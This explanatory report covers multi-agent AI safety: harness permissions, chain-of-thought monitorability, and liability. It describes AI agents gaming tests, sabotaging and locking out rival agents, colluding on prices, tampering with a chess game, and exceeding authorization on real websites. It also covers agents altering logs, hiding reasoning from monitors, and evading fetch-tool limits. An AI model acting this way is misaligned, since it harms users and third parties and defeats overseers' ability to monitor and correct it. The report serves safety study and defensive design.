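Zhao and colleagues apply the term "reward hacking" too broadly, to the whole gap between passing tests and having a working program. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the test inputs, which is clearly cheating. But an agent that builds each feature honestly and fails to connect them has made an ordinary engineering mistake. In both cases, the developer gets a report full of passed tests and a program that doesn't work.

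The remedy is evidence that the optimizing model has never seen, such as hidden tests, which lose their value if the results keep guiding revisions. Wahi adds that fresh questions won't reveal a flaw in the judge if the same judge grades them, and that a panel of judges may share a bias toward long answers or familiar phrases. Another precaution is to include a canary, a question whose official answer is deliberately wrong, because a model that gives that answer has probably found the answer key.

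### Agents with incompatible instructions

The models in these examples were working on the same task. Anthropic also tested agents whose goals couldn't all be achieved. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite a single Python program on a shared server, each into a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

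All the models quickly concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing their work. Their sabotage of each other included disabling accounts, repeatedly shutting down the others' programs and disguising their own. In many runs, one agent won by locking out the rest. In some, agents gave up and refused to escalate.

Newer models reached a truce much more often. Mythos 5 did so in 98 percent of its runs, while in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. But the more capable models weren't always more restrained, as the Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace.

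A truce between agents can also fail their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The losers then willingly handed over the project and gave up on what their users had asked for, though those users had never agreed to the contest. An agent that finds its instructions conflict with another user's should stop and report the conflict, because agents have no authority to decide whose instructions count.

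### When agents think alike

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they can all make the same mistake. When 30 agents in an Anthropic experiment started a programming project at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In one run of another Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a job queue with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million requests, and it accepted 117.

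Similarity between models can also eliminate competition. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each sold the same product and tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Each agent followed its instructions, at the buyers' expense.

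Agents did better when they didn't depend on each other. A team of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws in open-source software, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The team used about four times as many tokens and searched more widely. In the code that both methods examined, they were about equally efficient. Only 12 findings were common to both, so the methods complement each other.

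Building a game together was harder, and all of the games were bad. In teams of up to 80 agents, the older models proposed hundreds of changes that nobody merged into the shared code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got its changes merged.

### Safe parts, unsafe combinations

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can combine models for harmful purposes even when each model has passed safety tests. A developer that tests only its own model will therefore miss some of the risk.

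Ordinary tools can also become riskier in combination. The September 2023 essay *LLMs and Tool Use*, published on Schneier on Security, observes that looking up information carries a modest risk and that sending messages or operating physical devices carries a larger one. A model that can do both is riskier than you would expect from either tool alone. Developers should therefore test the safety of the complete system, with the tools and permissions it will have in use, and repeat the tests when they add a new model or tool.

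### Bounded services or general agents

This bears on an older dispute about whether AI systems built from many limited parts are safer than a single general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that they are. A translation service, for example, may need vast knowledge of the world, but its task ends when it returns the translated text. A system whose task has an end has little use for self-preservation or extra resources, and developers can test a stable product thoroughly before releasing it. Drexler expected services like this to cover more and more tasks, including developing new services, until together they could do anything a general agent could.

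Drexler's recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how to organize AI services. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialized systems carry out limited tasks, and monitors look for problems. Trust comes from this structure, so no single part has to be reliable. Giving models opposing roles should also make it harder for them to conspire. In his 2019 report, Drexler warned that services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build. He also called for more study of when a collection of services starts to act like an agent.

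The writer Gwern argues the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His first argument, an economic one, is that people want results more than advice, and that a person who has to approve each step slows everything down. If human approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later the human's job was to pick among the engines' suggestions. By about 2007, human errors, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

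His second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose what to read, how long to compute and which tools to use will learn more and answer better than one that only responds to the input it is given. An agent can also choose to do nothing, so in principle it never has to do worse than a tool.

Gwern has been right about what people build. Language models now call tools in loops and work toward goals with little supervision, and Orchestrator-8B got better results at lower cost because it had learned when to call other models. But agents don't automatically know when not to use their tools. GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam dropped by 14 points when it could call other models. This is consistent with Gwern's argument, because he assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

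CaMeL provides the best evidence for Drexler on safety. GPT-4.1 was easy to deceive, but careful structure cut the success rate of attacks on it from 36.1 percent to zero without changing the model. Anthropic also found that agents cooperate well when they treat each other as tools and poorly when they treat each other as independent peers, which supports him too. Boundary laundering qualifies his claim, because safe parts made a safe whole only after Peters-Gill and colleagues secured the connections between them.

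The migration experiment is harder to reconcile with Drexler's view. Rewriting a program in another language is a limited task with a clear end, yet the agents fought to protect their access and their work because they needed both to finish. The price-fixing agents also pose a problem for his view, since they colluded despite having opposing interests. Drexler could reply that neither experiment had the structure he recommends. The migration agents had no manager and far too much power over the server. To prevent collusion, he relies on differently trained models with limited communication, whereas Anthropic's agents were alike.

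That reply is reasonable, but it means that limiting each agent's task isn't enough. A chain of command that exists only in the prompt may not be enough either. One version of the instructions for Anthropic's games made a single agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference. A better test of Drexler's proposal would repeat the migration with software that lets only one agent change the server and sends any conflict between instructions to a person.

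## What people can inspect and limit when models call each other

Referring a conflict between agents to a person helps only if that person can find out what the agents did. When models exchange text, the harness can save every message for someone to read later. Latent tokens are vectors that carry one network's internal state into another, and people can't read them the way they read text.

Harini and colleagues found that a version of the chess system LLAMIA without latent tokens was barely better than guessing at predicting which puzzles people would find interesting. A log of LLAMIA's text would therefore omit most of the information it used for that task.

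The harness could also save the latent tokens. They could be recreated from a record of the board position and the software versions, since the position determines them. An investigator with the weights could then replace the tokens with others to test whether they affected the answer, though this would not show what the tokens meant.

Calling a chess engine carries little risk because the engine computes only chess. Two language models could exchange almost anything, such as the made-up facts in Cheng and colleagues' test. Those two models exchanged no text messages, so a message log would have been empty and software that scans messages for prompt injection would have had nothing to check.

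*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. In chess, software could test such a translator by asking where the pieces are and which move the engine prefers. But a translator could answer all of these questions correctly and still leave out part of the reasoning.

### The argument for readable reasoning

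The choice between text and vectors also arises inside a single model. Most leading models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should try to keep this text readable, because people and software can check it for signs of planned misbehavior.

Their argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes each token through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes a token and reads it back. Any long enough sequence of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as the model's memory. Because models learn from human writing, they tend to use words in their ordinary sense.

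A model has to write down some of its reasoning on hard tasks, but on easier ones it may do so without needing to, and harmless-looking text is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Even so, when models have exploited a flaw in a test, their written reasoning has often shown it, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could easily lose this advantage. If training rewards only correct answers, the text may drift from normal English. If training also rewards reasoning that looks safe, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. New designs could remove the need for text, as LatentMAS does for all but its last agent.

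The paper recommends that developers measure how well they can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them before releasing the model. It proposes monitoring in addition to other safety methods, since any monitor will miss some misbehavior. A developer who connects two models could likewise accept latent tokens only where they improve results enough to justify losing a readable record.

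### Readable text can still mislead

The main objection is that a model's written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways this can happen. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra tokens to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

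Each problem needs its own test. A researcher could check for justifications written afterwards by telling a model that a grandmaster recommends a certain chess move. If the model switches to that move and its reasoning never mentions the recommendation, the reasoning is incomplete. The researcher can test whether the written steps matter by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. The researcher can also test for hidden information by rewording the steps without altering their meaning. A drop in accuracy suggests that the exact words carried information beyond their stated meaning.

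*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the accuracy of a model's reasoning and its usefulness to a monitor as separate questions, because a monitor can overlook the important sentence in accurate reasoning or get enough warning from inaccurate reasoning. It adds that with agents, people also have to check the step from reasoning to action. A better monitor can make sense of awkward text, but no monitor can recover information the model never wrote, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) considers such missing information the most serious failure.

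### What happened in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. In one test quoted by Gizmodo, simply telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI said that the worrying results came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that the company had found no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary text.

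*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", running some layers repeatedly before writing a token. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this design. If the reports are right, Astra can take more steps between tokens than an ordinary transformer, which would weaken the first part of Korbak and colleagues' argument.

Other companies reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than the company's past models, though Argon's reasoning was still legible. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better than an earlier model at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

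According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), better pretraining and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without text, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can make it better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their chain of thought.

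Training can also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports improvements even for models whose reasoning had already become less informative, but nobody has established how well these gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. Monitoring is still worth having. Davies and Bearman call an incident involving Hugging Face arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned agent activity. OpenAI concluded afterward that its monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

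Even a complete text log may need interpreting. In a report on misaligned agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its subagents' reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume that readers would have struggled to understand the original.

### Reasoning that only the provider can read

A company that builds on a commercial model usually can't read the model's full reasoning. Suppose a chess site's orchestrator asks such a model whether a player has been cheating, and the model wrongly answers yes. The site's staff can see the question, the tool calls and the answer, but they have to ask the provider whether the model misread a game, relied on a planted comment or guessed.

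The chess site could require an explanation with every answer, but that would be weaker evidence than the model's reasoning. Training rewards visible answers for looking helpful and harmless, but usually doesn't put that pressure directly on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether developers should show reasoning to users, because users could report problems but developers might then train the reasoning to look respectable. Hiding the reasoning from the chess site may help keep it informative for the provider.

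Davies and Bearman propose giving raw reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. There is some precedent in a pilot assessment where several developers shared internal models and their raw reasoning with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A chess site probably wouldn't qualify, but it could choose a provider whose models an outside evaluator had examined this way.

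### A chess function or a command line

The site has more control over what its models can do. The narrowest useful chess tool takes a position and returns one legal move. If there are about 35 legal moves, a reply carries log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits, roughly as much as a single letter. That is too little to hold a planted instruction, and the caller can't use the tool to open a file or send a message.

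A player could still use it to cheat in a live game, because a position doesn't show whether the game is over. The site could instead ask for the ID of a finished game, because its software can check whether that game is over.

A developer could instead give the model a general command line on the computer where the engine runs. This takes less work and lets the model change the engine's settings or analyze files in bulk, but it also lets the model change the game. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues gave models this kind of access and told them to beat a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 percent of its runs and succeeded in about 6 percent. DeepSeek-R1 tried in more than a tenth of its runs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which weren't trained to reason at length, tried only after the researchers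 told them that normal play wouldn't work.

The engine was far too strong for any of these models to beat fairly, so they would have lost with a function that accepted only legal moves.

Later models still exploit flawed tasks, though the tests that show this did not involve chess. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models eight opportunities to score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model had to summarize several articles and could pass by inventing a summary of one that was missing. Every model took such opportunities at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 least.

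In tests of four open-weight models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 percent. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw reduced exploitation considerably but didn't eliminate it, so developers can't rely on the prompt to make up for a tool that permits too much.

The newest models may be less likely to exceed their authorization. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and tested whether they would go beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Zero failures in 100 runs, for example, would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

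### Live internet access

The internet is the broadest tool that developers commonly give a model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behavior on real websites:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted;
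- working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified them and briefed the White House. It considers the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

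Loupia (2026) reports in *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a form with false testimony about an unsolved murder during a test, and that two months passed before anyone noticed. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately enabled internet access when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests. That is a sensible response, at least until the tests have narrower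 tools, though a test without live websites may not predict how a model will behave on them.

Developers can also narrow web access without removing it. Willison (2025) describes a version of Anthropic's fetching tool that won't open addresses the model makes up. This blocks a common way of stealing data, in which an attacker plants an instruction for the model to put private information into a web address and request it. But the tool accepts addresses from the user's messages, and many applications paste outside text into those messages. Limiting the tool to a list of approved sites is stricter.

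### Limits on a whole tree of calls

Permissions, like budgets, need a limit that covers the whole tree. A harness can require permissions to shrink at each delegation, so that a subagent gets only the part of its caller's permissions that it needs. If Pₙ is the set of permitted actions at level *n*, the rule is

Pₙ₊₁ ⊆ Pₙ.

A chess site's orchestrator might be allowed to read games, run the engine and email students, while its analysis subagent can only run the engine. Someone who takes over the subagent can't email anyone directly, but can have it return text that gets the orchestrator to send an email. These limits also fail if a subagent has a command line and can start new programs outside the harness. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, says Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found subagents gaining extra permissions in less than 0.01 percent of completions, which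 could still mean up to a hundred cases in a million completions.

Caps on depth and spending prevent runaway growth in the number of calls, such as the 155 that result when each agent starts five others for three levels. Neither cap does much to stop an agent that can cause harm with a single call, such as one that submits a false police tip. A cap can also stop a job halfway, after an agent has deleted the old records but before it has written the new ones, so the harness should reserve enough of the budget to finish or undo a change.

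The harness can wait for a person's approval before irreversible acts, such as payments, deletions and messages to strangers. It is hard to decide which acts should need approval. Even fetching a web page is irreversible if the address contains private data, because nobody can take the data back. People also stop paying attention when they get too many requests. If a tenth of the 155 calls in a tree need approval, someone who runs ten such jobs a day has to answer about 155 requests. People will probably answer more carefully if only a few serious acts need approval.

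Software can make some of these decisions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models that aggressively probe or escape a test environment, or unexpectedly get internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier can check every call, but only for behavior its developers anticipated.

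If each agent has its own identity and credentials, a service can see which agent made a request and block that agent without stopping the others. This would have helped in Anthropic's migration experiment, where agents disguised their programs and disabled each other's accounts. Boundary laundering would still have worked, because every message in that attack came from a genuine agent with the right credentials.

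Finally, the harness can keep one log for the whole tree of calls. Each entry should record the agent, the call that started it, the request, the reply, the permissions in force and the cost. With separate logs, an investigator might find the email that leaked a student's data but not the subagent whose reply prompted it. The harness should write the log itself, since Anthropic has described test cases in which agents altered records and mislabeled transcripts.

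A log only records what happened, and people have to search the right part of it to find problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorized access to outside systems. The search missed some transcripts with internet access, including one from January containing a fourth case that Anthropic didn't find until August. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs. Software flagged 9.2 million of these, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

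### When several companies are involved

A chess site might combine a language model from one company, an engine server from another and its own harness. If the combination harms someone, each company can blame a part that another company supplied.

The same outside partner built the evaluations behind all four incidents in Anthropic's search. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. That company had no agreement with Anthropic or the partner about how to run the test.

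The company that offers a service is usually the first to answer to the customer for it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline could still try to recover its losses from a supplier if its contract allowed that.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person can claim against the maker of the finished product or the maker of a defective component, and if both are liable, can recover the full amount from either. A court can presume that a product was defective if the company doesn't disclose relevant evidence, which gives every company in the chain a reason to keep good logs. The directive covers injury,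 property damage and loss of personal data files, so it wouldn't help a student who lost a chess game because of bad advice. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, which might include a hobbyist's Stockfish server, but a company that builds such software into its product can still be liable.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep automatic logs. It also requires a written agreement between each system's provider and the suppliers of its components. An ordinary chess tutor is unlikely to count as high-risk, but its developer could use the same kind of agreement. That agreement should specify who controls internet access, who can stop a running agent, how long each company keeps its logs and how soon it must report an incident. If a company hides its model's reasoning, the agreement should also require that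 company to examine the reasoning after an incident and report what it finds.
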